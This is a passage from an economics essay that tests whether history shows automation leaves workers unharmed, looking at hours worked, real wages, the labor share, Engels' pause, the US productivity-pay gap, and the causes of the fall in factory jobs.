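The second explanation fits the 1930s. In December 1930 US Steel was operating at 38 percent of capacity but had as many employees as a year earlier, because it had cut the average week from 46.2 to 34.4 hours. The number of employees therefore did not reflect a fall of about a quarter in total hours worked.

*Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013) describes how President Herbert Hoover had urged employers to spread work in this way. Between June 1930 and June 1932, the average factory week fell from 44.5 to 32.8 hours and the number of factory workers fell from 7.56 million to 5.10 million, so total factory hours halved. If the week had stayed at 44.5 hours, employers would have needed only about 3.76 million workers for the remaining work, so shorter weeks kept roughly 1.3 million more people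 on the payroll. Hoover's campaign was not the only cause of the shorter weeks, since employers usually cut hours in a recession. But shorter weeks accounted for 52 percent of the fall in total factory hours during his campaign, compared with about 36 percent of a typical fall in the 1920s.

In August 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt went further and asked employers to sign an agreement that capped the week at 35 hours and set a minimum wage. The average factory week fell from 42.9 to 33.8 hours by November. Factory employment rose over those months while total factory hours fell, so someone looking only at the number of jobs would wrongly conclude that demand for labor had recovered.

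Law and union pressure may also explain why Europeans now work less than Americans. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites research finding that labor market regulation explains most of the difference, and that unions in declining industries campaigned for it with the slogan "work less, work all". The unions wanted to save jobs, but shorter weeks do not necessarily save them. *Examination of the Correlation between Working Time Reduction and Employment* (2019) describes a study of France, which shortened its standard week in 1982. Employees who had worked 40 hours before the reform were more likely to lose their jobs than similar employees who had already worked 36 to 39. The losses fell mainly on people paid around the minimum wage, which had also risen, so an hour of their work cost employers more.

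### Evidence that separates the explanations

Working hours can fall because employers need less labor or because workers choose more free time over more income. The first should happen when jobs are scarce and wages are weak, the second when wages are rising and employers are competing for staff. The years around the First World War fit the second pattern. Unemployment fell sharply, real wages rose by more than 18 percent between 1914 and 1919, and the average factory week fell from about 55 to 51 hours.

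Whaples compared 274 cities and 118 industries in this period. He found that economic growth and the higher wages it brought explained about half of the fall in the working week. Lower immigration explained about a fifth, because many immigrants had accepted very long hours, and stronger unions explained about a seventh. Some of the fall also seems to have come directly from machines, through factories' rapid switch to electric power. The share for wages may be too high, because across cities in 1919, wages that were 1 percent higher went with hours only 0.05 to 0.13 percent shorter. At that rate, an 18 percent raise would shorten the week by at most 2.3 percent, less than a third of the actual fall.

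Lottery winners provide separate evidence for the income effect, since a prize makes people richer without changing their wages or their employers' need for them. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a study of Swedish winners by Cesarini and colleagues, who found that each additional krona of unearned income lowered winners' earnings by about a tenth of a krona, with a lasting effect. Unlike a raise, a prize does not increase the pay lost by taking an hour off, so this evidence cannot show that the income effect outweighed the substitution effect over a century.

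Workers at the Kellogg cereal company had an unusually direct choice between shorter hours and more pay. The company had introduced a six-hour day during the Depression, and after the war 87 percent of the women and 71 percent of the men voted to return to it. By 1957 most departments had switched to eight hours, and workers, especially men, said they wanted the extra pay. Management also had a reason to encourage longer shifts, because benefits such as health insurance cost the same however long an employee worked. Still, many of these workers could have kept the shorter day and gave it up, which suggests that they valued more goods above more free time.

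The timing of the American decline in hours is harder to reconcile with free choice. Prime-age men, including those without jobs, averaged 49.8 hours of work a week in 1920 and 41.4 in 1940. That drop was about two-thirds of their decline over the whole century, although productivity grew in the other decades too. Their hours did not return to the earlier level after the Depression, averaging 41.5 in 1950.

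The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which required many employers to pay time and a half for long weeks, may be one reason the working week became shorter. Neumann and colleagues think the overtime rule had little effect until the end of 1940, because the average factory week was already under 37 hours. It could have kept weeks short after the war, when demand for labor was strong. Winship concedes that the law might explain why the working week was 14 percent shorter in 1947 than in 1929, but he says it cannot explain the longer decline. He credits productivity growth, which let employers shorten the week without cutting pay or profits. But a 14 percent cut is about three-fifths of the 22 percent decline between 1915 and 1959, so if the law and the Depression caused all of that cut, productivity growth would explain less than half of the decline. That is an extreme assumption, since hours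 had been falling before 1929 and might have kept falling without the law or the Depression.

For recent years, the household survey records why people worked short weeks. In 2025, 36.6 million Americans worked fewer than 35 hours in an average week, and 4.8 million of them, or 13 percent, gave economic reasons such as slack business or failure to find full-time work. This suggests that a lack of demand from employers explains only a small part of today's short weeks, but the answers have the same weakness as those of men who left the labor force, because people who have adapted to a shortage of work may no longer mention it.

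### Less work per person and more income

As machines spread, paid work per person fell and incomes rose. Between 1915 and 1959, output per hour in the United States tripled and hours per adult fell by 22 percent, so output per adult rose to about 2.3 times its 1915 level (3 × 0.78). The employment rate was 56 percent in both years, so it reflects neither change.

Paid work per person in the United States fell between 1915 and 1959 as machines spread. Boppart and Krusell found a similar decline across developed countries over more than a century. Whether the decline was a loss for workers depends on why it happened. The evidence from before 1929 suggests that hours fell because workers could afford shorter weeks. In the 1930s, however, many people wanted more hours than they could get. But factory output collapsed along with hours. If machines had caused the shortage of work, output would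 have held up while hours fell, so the Depression is weak evidence that automation made labor unnecessary.

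## Checking wages and labor's share of income

Automation can also hurt workers by lowering what an hour of work pays, and in that case employment may not change at all.

Suppose a town has 100 adults who all need a job to live. Employers there will hire L people at an hourly wage of $40 − $0.20 × L, so they hire more people when the wage is lower. With all 100 at work, the wage is $20. New machines then take over some of the tasks, and employers will pay $5 less per hour for any given number of workers. Everyone still has to work, so people accept lower pay until employers will hire all 100 of them, at $15. Employment has not changed, but each worker has lost a quarter of her pay. If the machines had instead made the remaining tasks more valuable, so that employers would pay $5 more than before, the wage would have risen to $25 and employment would still have been 100.

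If pensions, savings or a partner's income let people refuse any job that pays less than $18, employers hire 85 workers, the number at which $35 − $0.20 × L = $18. Fifteen people stop working, and the others lose only $2 an hour. The same fall in demand for labor can therefore lower pay, reduce employment or do both, depending on how many people can afford not to work.

### Six checks on a wage series

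The most basic check is to adjust wages for prices. A wage that rises from $20 to $24 has grown by 20 percent, but if prices rise by 25 percent over the same years, it buys 4 percent less, because $24 now buys only what $19.20 did before ($24 ÷ 1.25). Economists call the adjusted figure the real wage.

The result depends on which prices the analyst uses. A consumer price index tracks what households buy, including food, rent and imports. The GDP deflator tracks the prices of everything a country produces, including machinery and exports. Suppose weavers' wages rise by 10 percent, the price of their cloth stays the same, and the price of bread rises by 20 percent. Weavers who spend half their income on each face prices that are 10 percent higher, so they are no better off. Their employer sells only cloth, so labor has become 10 percent more expensive relative to what he sells. The consumer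 index is the right one for judging living standards, and the deflator for judging whether employers kept a larger share of what workers produced.

Average pay can also rise while most workers' pay stays the same. If five people earn $15, $18, $20, $25 and $42 an hour, their average pay is $24 and the median, the pay of the person in the middle, is $20. If the best-paid person's wage rises to $72, the average rises to $30 and the median stays at $20.

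Changes in who is working can move the average even when nobody's pay changes. A company employs clerks at $20 an hour and engineers at $40:

| | Clerks | Engineers | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | $30.00 |
| If machines replace 25 clerks | 25 | 50 | $33.33 |
| If the company hires 50 more clerks | 100 | 50 | $26.67 |

When machines eliminate low-paid jobs, average pay rises by 11 percent, so a loss for workers looks like a gain. When more low-paid people find work, the average falls by 11 percent. An analyst can avoid both errors by following the same people over time or by keeping each group's share of the workforce at its starting level.

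Typical pay can rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) reports that the real hourly pay of typical American workers jumped by 5.3 percent in the second quarter of 2020. The most likely reason is that the pandemic's layoffs fell most heavily on restaurants, hotels and shops, which pay little.

Employers may give part of a raise as benefits, so those need checking too. If a worker's wage stays at $20 an hour while her employer's spending on her health insurance and pension rises from $4 to $7 an hour, her total pay has grown by 12.5 percent. She may be no better off, though, if the insurance costs more without covering more.

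The last check is the labor share, the fraction of income paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price of output × output)

Dividing the top and bottom by hours and by the price of output gives:

labor share = (hourly pay ÷ price of output) ÷ output per hour

The labor share falls whenever hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, grows more slowly than productivity. If output per hour rises by 50 percent and hourly pay by 35 percent, a labor share of 60 percent falls to 54 percent (60 × 1.35 ÷ 1.5). Workers in this example are much better off, but they receive a smaller part of what the economy produces.

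### Engels' pause

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*, the German socialist Friedrich Engels described an industrial boom whose gains went to factory owners. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) argued in *Engels' pause* that Engels was largely right about the first half of the nineteenth century. The number of British jobs grew roughly in line with the population during those years, so the problem does not show up in the job count.

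Allen compared two existing series. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley had estimated output per worker, and Charles Feinstein had estimated the average earnings of manual workers and divided them by the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen's annual growth rates show when the gap opened:

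| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

To find out who received the gains, Allen estimated labor income by multiplying the real wage by the number of workers, and land income by multiplying rent by the cultivated area. He subtracted both from national income and treated the remainder as profit, so any error in the wages, rents or national income carries over into the profit estimate. By this method, labor's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent. Business records give some independent support, since they imply returns of 9 to 13 percent in the cotton industry around 1800, close to Allen's estimate of about 10 percent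 for the whole economy.

Allen argues that wages paused because the new technology needed more capital than the country had. Inventions raised demand for machines and factories, and because capital was scarce, its owners earned high profits. They saved and reinvested much of that income, while workers saved little. As capital accumulated, each worker had more equipment, and eventually wages grew along with output. Allen's growth estimates fit this sequence, since growth in capital per worker added only 0.13 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.37 points between 1830 and 1860. Simulations from a mathematical model he built on these assumptions also reproduced both the pause and the recovery.

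Some historians deny that the pause happened. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the standard series, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen is not convinced that either of Clark's series is an improvement.

The Economist accepts that wages grew slowly but disputes the reason. It argues that steam power spread slowly, supplying only about 160,000 horsepower in all of Britain by 1830, as much as 1,000 modern cars, so productivity grew slowly and wages did too. Slow productivity growth explains why wages could not have risen very fast, but not why they rose more slowly than output. The magazine adds that wages grew no more slowly during the pause than in the half-century before it, but Allen's figures show growth of 0.39 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and none from 1800 to 1830.

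The magazine's better argument is that war and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive, so wages look much better when adjusted by the GDP deflator instead of the consumer index. On this account, employers paid workers a fair share of sales revenue, but the higher cost of living cancelled the gain. This is the weavers' example on a national scale, and it implies that politicians were to blame rather than machines.

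Allen's data support only part of the food-price explanation. The labor share in current prices needs no price index, because wages and output are both measured in the money of the day. By that measure, labor's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, or by a tenth, compared with about a sixth in his main series. Food prices therefore probably explain some of the gap between wages and output, but employers and investors still received a growing share of income. Allen sets the food-price explanation aside because his model fits the record without it. That is a weak reason, since a model can fit while leaving out a real cause. Parliament repealed the grain tariffs in 1846, and cheap American wheat arrived after 1870, so falling food prices may also account for part of the later rise in wages.

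The other main reply is that the population was growing fast. The Economist quotes the demographer Tony Wrigley, who thought it a "truly remarkable achievement" that workers' purchasing power grew at all under those conditions. Wrigley compares wages with what rapid population growth might have done to them, whereas Allen compares them with output. Both can be right, because new technology may have prevented a cut in workers' pay while the owners of capital took most of the measured gain.

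Overall, the record supports the argument from history well over a century but poorly over a working life. Between 1780 and 1900, output per worker rose to 2.8 times its starting level and the real wage to 2.5 times. But someone who started work in 1800 could have worked for thirty years without seeing the average real wage grow.

The Economist ends its argument by citing Crafts's judgment that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity at the expense of labor's share. If he is right, Britain's experience is not a precedent for an AI-driven collapse in wages, and its eventual recovery does not show that workers would recover from one.

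### Pay and productivity in the United States

Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) asks whether the same thing has happened again, since American technology advanced for decades while typical wages stagnated and profits soared. The usual evidence is the Economic Policy Institute's series, which compares net productivity with the real hourly pay and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers. Net productivity is output per hour after subtracting the wear and tear on buildings and equipment. These workers make up about 80 percent of the private-sector workforce, and they don't include highly paid managers. The changes below come from the Institute's quarterly figures.

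| Period | Net productivity | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to late 1979 | +117% | +91% |
| Late 1979 to late 1995 | +18% | −2% |
| Late 1995 to early 2026 | +63% | +36% |

From late 1979 to early 2026, productivity rose by 93 percent and typical pay by 34 percent. If pay had kept up with productivity, it would now be about 45 percent higher. *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*, from the teachers' union AFT, puts the shortfall at 43 percent, or almost $23,000 a year for a full-time worker on the median wage.

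Employment statistics do not show the worst of this period. Typical pay fell after late 1978 and did not pass its earlier level until the end of 1998. Over roughly the same two decades, the share of American adults with a job rose from about 60 to 64 percent.

Measured pay growth depends on the price index. If the index overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year, true pay growth since 1979 would be about 68 percent, twice the published figure. If the same index adjusted both pay and productivity, the correction would raise both equally and leave the gap between them unchanged.

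The Institute attributes the whole gap to inequality, partly between workers and owners and partly among workers. A rough calculation shows that both parts matter. If the labor share had fallen from 63 to 52.8 percent since 1979, average pay would still have risen by about 62 percent (1.93 × 52.8 ÷ 63 = 1.62), far more than the 34 percent that typical workers received. The rest of the increase must have gone to better-paid employees. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, real wages at the 90th percentile, which one worker in ten exceeds, grew by an average of 1.1 percent a year from 1979 to 2025, or about 65 percent in total.

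Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) presents the argument that business investment made the economy so much larger that workers may be better off with a smaller share of it. It cites the real income of the median household, which was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984. That is a gain, but household income also grows when more members of a household work or when they work longer hours, as many married women did in the 1980s and 1990s. In the Institute's series, typical hourly pay rose 33 percent over the same forty years. By either measure, typical workers gained much less than productivity growth made possible.

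### Measuring the labor share

Two official measures of the American labor share are at record lows, but their levels differ because they count different things. The older one divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which this share is below half. The other measure, which begins in 1947, covers only businesses outside farming and divides labor compensation by the current-dollar value those businesses add (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The first estimate of this share for the second quarter of 2026 was 52.9 percent, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later lowered to 52.8 percent (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter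 2026*).

Housing accounts for some of the difference. Gross domestic income includes rents and an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. Almost none of that income goes to employees, so a rise in rents lowers the labor share even if employers pay the same as before.

Self-employment is harder to handle. A self-employed plumber who earns $90,000 a year receives part of that for his labor and part as a return on his van and tools, but no record divides the two. A measure that counts only employees' pay treats none of the $90,000 as labor income. If he takes a job with a plumbing company and does the same work, the labor share rises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their labor as employees do. At $38 an hour for 2,000 hours, $76,000 of the plumber's income would count as labor and $14,000 as capital.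 Changing that assumption can shift the whole series. Allen faced the same problem in Britain, where most businesses belonged to people who worked in them. He deducted the owners' labor from profits, valuing it at what salaried employees earned.

Depreciation also matters, because income that a company spends on replacing worn-out equipment is not available to workers or owners. Suppose workers receive $55 of every $100 of income and $15 covers depreciation. The labor share is 55 percent of gross income and about 65 percent of the $85 left after depreciation. If companies switch to computers that wear out sooner, so that depreciation rises to $20 and workers receive $52, the gross share falls to 52 percent but the net share is still 65 percent. Both official measures are gross, so part of their decline could reflect a shift to shorter-lived equipment. This will matter more as companies buy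 AI chips that they expect to replace within a few years.

### Automation or lost bargaining power

The argument from history holds for jobs, but it holds for wages only if something other than automation caused typical pay to stagnate.

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2022) attributes between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to the relative wage declines of groups that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and country of birth. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016, based on which industries employed the group, how quickly those industries automated, and how much of the group's work there was routine. For example, if a group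 earned 40 percent of its pay from routine work in one industry, and machines took over a quarter of that work, the group would have lost 10 percent of its tasks. They then compared these losses with each group's change in hourly pay.

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, blame policy instead. They say that Congress let the minimum wage lose value, that the law failed to protect union organizers from hostile employers, and that policymakers tolerated high unemployment. In a competitive labor market, they argue, an employer who pays too little loses workers to rivals, so a large change in wages suggests a change in the demand for labor, and technology is the obvious possible cause. But changing jobs can mean finding new child care, a new commute and new health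 insurance, so an employer can pay a worker somewhat less than her work is worth without losing her. Many wages are then possible at the same level of employment, and bargaining power determines which one she gets.

Bivens and Zipperer support this by comparing when productivity and pay grew. Productivity grew by more than 2.7 percent a year in each of the business cycles between 1957 and 1973, when typical pay was rising quickly, but by only about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. In the late 1990s, the internet was spreading and unemployment was unusually low. Typical pay in the Institute's pay series rose by 6.5 percent between the end of 1995 and the end of 2000, after sixteen years without growth. If faster technological change lowered pay, the late 1990s should have been a bad time for workers.

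Bivens and Zipperer's second line of evidence is the extra pay that college graduates earn. After adjusting for age, sex, race and similar differences, graduates earned about 35 percent more than other workers in 1979, 63 percent more in 2000 and 67 percent more in both 2010 and 2023. If computers had been raising the demand for graduates, this premium should have kept growing as computers spread through workplaces. Bivens and Zipperer also cite research by Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, which attributes most of the earlier increase to slower growth in the supply of graduates.

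Other rich countries had access to the same machines as the United States, but their workers often fared differently. Among Americans aged 25 to 64 who had finished high school but not college, the share with a job fell from 76.7 percent in 2000 to 70.6 percent in 2022. The share rose from 70.4 to 82.7 percent in Germany and fell by one percentage point or less in Canada and France.

This evidence is stronger against an older theory than against Acemoglu and Restrepo's. The older theory is that new technology favors graduates in general, which a flat college premium contradicts. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that machines take particular tasks from particular groups, including some within the same level of education, which can continue while the overall premium stays flat. They also report that their result holds after adjusting for the decline of unions and changes in companies' market power.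 The timing evidence is hard to apply to their theory because productivity measures how much output all technology adds, and a machine that replaces a worker while saving little money would raise productivity very little. They conclude that automation could greatly increase inequality while producing only modest productivity gains.

Their method compares groups, so it shows only who lost relative to whom, and this limit matters for the argument from history. If exposed workers' pay falls 10 percent relative to other workers' pay, their pay may have dropped by 10 percent while everyone else's stayed the same, or it may have stayed the same while everyone else's rose. The figure of 50 to 70 percent therefore describes the spread of wages, not how much automation changed the average.

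The two explanations can also overlap. Suppose a new machine alone would lower pay at a factory by $1 an hour, and losing the union alone would also lower it by $1, but the two together lower it by $5. Either keeping the union or keeping out the machine would then have saved workers $4 an hour. One researcher could truthfully attribute 80 percent of the loss to automation, and another could attribute 80 percent to lost bargaining power. Bivens and Zipperer describe devices that employers use to strengthen their position, such as the black boxes in long-haul trucks. Truckers first carried these to prove they had rested, and manufacturers now sell them to employers as a way to avoid paying for time when the truck is not moving. Bivens and Zipperer argue that a strong union could have used the same records to claim pay for hours spent waiting at ports.

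The overlap makes it unlikely that either account is complete, but the dispute matters for policy. In May, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) argued that technology mostly sets the pace of growth while policies and institutions determine who benefits. It therefore recommended prioritizing stronger unions, better social insurance and lower unemployment over AI-specific rules. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about the past, those policies could still soften automation's effect on pay, but automation itself would remain a cause of harm.

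### Wages and profits in 2026

Real wages are falling in the United States. Lichtenberg reported that average hourly earnings rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026, the slowest growth since May 2021, while inflation was near 4 percent. An hour's pay therefore bought about 1 percent less than a year earlier, even though unemployment had fallen to 4.0 percent.

The fall in real wages is weak evidence that AI is lowering pay. If inflation had been 2 percent, the same raises would have increased real wages by 1 percent. AI is unlikely to have sped up inflation, because a technology that lets companies produce more cheaply should, if anything, slow it down. Wages also tend to lag behind a burst of inflation, because many employers adjust pay only once a year. In the Institute's series, typical real pay fell by 2.6 percent between early 2021 and the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's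 release, and had recovered by the spring of 2024. Some of that fall probably came from a change in the mix of workers, as low-paid people returned to jobs they had lost in the pandemic.

Wage growth before adjusting for inflation is a better place to look for AI's influence. The Economic Policy Institute's *Nominal Wage Tracker* recorded growth of 4.0 percent in January 2025 and 3.7 to 3.8 percent in January 2026, so the November figure continues a slowdown. AI could be contributing by weakening demand for labor, but a general slowdown in hiring would produce the same pattern, and the two can't be distinguished from the national average alone.

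The Economist proposed a more demanding test in May. It expected the first signs of serious disruption to be sharply rising productivity together with weak real wages, a jump in profits, and growth in output per person above about 2.5 percent a year, which no leading economy has sustained since 1300. Productivity growth is healthy but not extraordinary. It was 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), slower than in the 1960s. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent, while unit labor costs, the labor cost of producing one unit of output, fell 0.7 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Together these figures imply that hourly compensation grew at an annual rate of about 2.9 percent (1.036 × 0.993 = 1.029), more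 slowly than productivity even before adjusting for inflation. A large shift from wages to profits would look like this at the start, but quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and one quarter cannot establish a trend.

The record-low labor share fits the same explanation, but the AI boom could lower it without replacing any workers. Suppose most of the economy earns $90 and pays $54 of it to workers, while companies that make chips and run data centers earn $10 and pay workers $2. The labor share is 56 percent. If the second group doubles, total income is $110 and workers receive $58, so the labor share falls to 52.7 percent although no one has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Axios notes that data centers can absorb billions of dollars while employing relatively few people. To distinguish this shift from the replacement of workers, we would need to know whether the labor share is falling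 within the industries that use AI, and whether pay there is falling behind pay elsewhere.

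## Separating shifts between sectors

Total employment can hold steady while workers leave whole industries. Farms employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Deming and colleagues found that blue-collar jobs, such as factory, construction and transport work, made up about 40 percent of employment from 1880 until 1960, then fell to 20 percent by 2010. Professional jobs, which include managers, teachers, engineers and doctors, grew from under 10 percent in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024.

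Automation is only one of several reasons workers change sectors. This matters for the move out of farming, which defenders of the argument from history often treat as their best example because machines took over most farm work and the next generations found other jobs.

### Why workers change sectors

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity grows quickly in one part of an economy and slowly in another. His best-known example of slow growth was a string quartet, which takes as many musicians and as much time to perform today as it did when the composer wrote it.

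Suppose a town has 120 workers. Sixty make one shirt an hour each, and the other 60 give one haircut an hour each. Employers compete for the same people, so everyone earns $20 an hour. Labor is the only cost, so a shirt and a haircut each sell for $20. New machines then let each shirtmaker produce two shirts an hour, so the price of a shirt falls to $10. The effect on jobs depends on what the townspeople buy with the money they save.

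| What people buy | Shirtmakers | Barbers | Shirts an hour | Haircuts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Same share of income on each | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Equal numbers of each | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| No more shirts than before | 30 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

If people buy shirts and haircuts in equal numbers, the shirt industry loses a third of its workers, and everyone can have a third more of both products. Total employment stays at 120. A haircut now costs twice as much as a shirt, although barbers work as they did before. Economists call this rise in the relative price of slow-improving services Baumol's cost disease.

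Employment stays at 120 because the example assumes that every displaced shirtmaker can become a barber. If only 10 of them could, the town would have 70 barbers giving 70 haircuts. People who wanted equal numbers of each would buy 70 shirts, which 35 workers can make, leaving 15 people without jobs. Baumol's mechanism explains where displaced workers go if they find new jobs, but it does not guarantee that they will find them.

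Rising incomes also move workers between sectors. A family that earns $1,000 a week and spends $400 of it on food might spend only $500 on food if its income doubled. Food's share of the budget would fall from 40 to 25 percent, while spending on everything else would rise from $600 to $1,500. Deming and colleagues say this is why farm employment fell as tractors and other machines made farmers more productive. They expect education and health care to behave differently, because people want to learn more and live longer as they grow richer.

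Trade can produce the same movement without any new machine. If the town keeps its old methods but starts buying 20 of its 60 shirts from abroad on credit, employment in the shirt industry falls from 60 to 40, just as it did when machines doubled output and people bought equal numbers of shirts and haircuts. Someone who saw only the job figures could not tell which had happened.

### Factory jobs as a count and as a share

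The number of American factory jobs peaked 26 years after manufacturing's share of private-sector jobs did. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, reports that the number rose after the Second World War to a peak of more than 19 million in 1979. It was fairly stable in the 1990s, then fell by 3.4 million, or 20 percent, between 2000 and 2007. The share peaked at 35 percent in 1953 and had dropped to just under 10 percent by 2016.

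Scott Alexander mixed up the two measures in his Slate Star Codex post on technological unemployment, which now has a correction at the top. He had compared the number of factory jobs with the percentage of men in the labor force and concluded that the trends did not match, because factory jobs collapsed around 2000 while men had been leaving the labor force since about 1960. A reader objected that he should compare two counts or two percentages. Alexander then found a graph of manufacturing's share of employment and wrote that it looked "totally different and changed all my conclusions", because the share had been falling for decades, much like men's participation.

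Alexander then decided that the share was misleading because women had entered the labor force and mostly taken jobs outside factories. Such a change does lower manufacturing's share, even if no factory cuts a job. If 30 of a town's 100 workers have factory jobs and 40 women then take office jobs, the share falls from 30 to 21 percent (30 ÷ 140). He could not find a graph that adjusted for this, so he went back to trusting the count.

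A rough calculation suggests that women's entry explains only a small part of the fall. Houseman's figures imply that about 12.4 million of about 125 million private-sector jobs in 2016 were in factories. About 28 million more women had jobs in 2000 than would have at the 1950 rate. Subtracting all 28 million from jobs outside manufacturing raises manufacturing's share in 2016 from about 10 to 13 percent. If factories had also kept every job they lost after 2000, the share would have been about 17 percent, still half its 1953 level. Most of the fall happened because the workforce was growing and the new workers, men as well as women, found jobs elsewhere. The falling share therefore reflects a real long-term change, but that change did not require anyone to lose a factory job.

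The count can mislead because it classifies workers by their employer. Manufacturers' payrolls shrank by about 700,000 between 1989 and 2000, while the number of temporary workers that agencies sent to factories grew by about a million. Statisticians count these people as service workers, even when they work on the same production line as the manufacturer's own employees. Counting them as manufacturing workers would turn the sector's 4 percent loss into a 1.3 percent gain.

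### Productivity or trade after 2000

Economists disagree about why factories lost so many jobs after 2000. Hicks and Devaraj (2015) of Ball State University published the most widely quoted estimate in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*. They attributed 87.8 percent of the losses between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth and 13.4 percent to trade, with growth in domestic demand offsetting 1.2 percent.

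Hicks and Devaraj also calculated that factories would have needed more than 20 million workers to make the goods of 2010 at the productivity of 2000, compared with the 12.1 million they actually employed. They warned that the gap of about 8 million is only an illustration, because people would have bought fewer goods if productivity had not risen.

In the shirt example, machines doubled output per worker, people bought equal numbers of shirts and haircuts, and the town made 80 shirts. Those would have taken 80 workers at the old productivity, so this method would give a figure of 40 jobs eliminated by machines, although the industry lost only 20. If people had instead kept spending the same share of their income on shirts, the figure would be 60, although the industry would have lost no jobs.

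Campbell (2017) objected to the starting date in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*. By the same reasoning, factory employment would have grown by 60 percent between 1987 and 2000 without productivity growth. Productivity grew at least as fast in those years as it did after 2000, but factory employment did not collapse, so productivity growth alone cannot explain the sudden drop after 2000.

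Houseman objected to the productivity figures. When a new computer is faster than last year's, statisticians count it as more output. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for the new model, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones, even if the same number of people built them. This adjustment is correct for measuring output, but it has nothing to do with automation. It raised measured output in the computer industry by more than 19,000 percent between 1977 and 2016, while the rest of manufacturing grew by 45 percent. Of the 8 million jobs in the Ball State illustration, 3.9 million are in computers and electronics, an industry that actually lost about 694,000 jobs.

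Between 1977 and 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private-sector employment as a whole. By the usual accounting, faster productivity growth explains 85 percent of that difference, but it explains only 39 percent when Houseman leaves out the computer industry.

Productivity can also rise because a company sends work abroad. Suppose a sofa factory has 50 people sewing covers, who each add $40,000 a year to the value of its products, and 50 building frames, who each add $100,000. Output per worker is $70,000. If the company moves the sewing to China, output per worker rises 43 percent, to $100,000, without any new machines. American sofa makers did move their sewing to China, and one large plant that government statistics classified as a maker of wood furniture turned out to import all of its furniture.

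The evidence that trade reduced manufacturing employment comes mainly from comparisons between places and industries. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets with different levels of competition from Chinese imports, and estimated that those imports explain a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In later work they found that areas with many routine manual jobs, the easiest to automate, had no net loss of employment, though the kinds of jobs changed. The effect of automation within manufacturing was strongest in the 1980s and much weaker by the 2000s, when the job losses came.

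Houseman also reviews a study of manufacturers that invested heavily in computers. If automation was replacing their workers, their costs should have fallen and their sales should have grown. But outside the computer industry, those whose productivity rose quickly were producing less, as we would expect if imports were driving the most labor-intensive producers out of business.

The size of trade's effect is uncertain. The Economic Policy Institute attributed 3.6 million lost factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 to growing trade deficits, which is more than the whole net loss in those years. This is possible if other changes added jobs, but it is far above the estimate for Chinese imports. That estimate covers only one country and one way trade affects employment, so automation didn't necessarily cause the other three quarters of the decline. Trade and automation are also hard to separate,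 because some American manufacturers responded to Chinese competition by buying labor-saving machines.

Hicks has continued to defend the productivity explanation, pointing out in *Our efficiency killed factory employment* that factory employment in Indiana faltered within months of the 2018 American tariffs on Chinese goods. But tariffs also make imported parts more expensive for American factories, and plants that closed a decade earlier do not reopen just because imports cost more. The failure of tariffs to restore jobs is therefore weak evidence that imports did not eliminate them.

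On balance, the evidence that trade caused the collapse in factory jobs after 2000 is stronger than the evidence that automation did, though nobody has measured automation's share precisely. The collapse is therefore a poor test of the argument from history. It does not show that machines suddenly made factory workers unnecessary, and whether the workers later found jobs reflects recovery from import competition as much as recovery from automation.

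### What made room in services

Workers who left farms and factories, and the many more who never entered them, mostly found jobs in services. Three changes helped create those jobs.

The first shift was the movement of unpaid household work into the market as women took paid jobs. In the United States, most of this change is probably over, because the employment rate of prime-age women has barely risen since 2000. Families still do a lot of unpaid work, especially care for elderly relatives, and paying for more of it could create jobs again.

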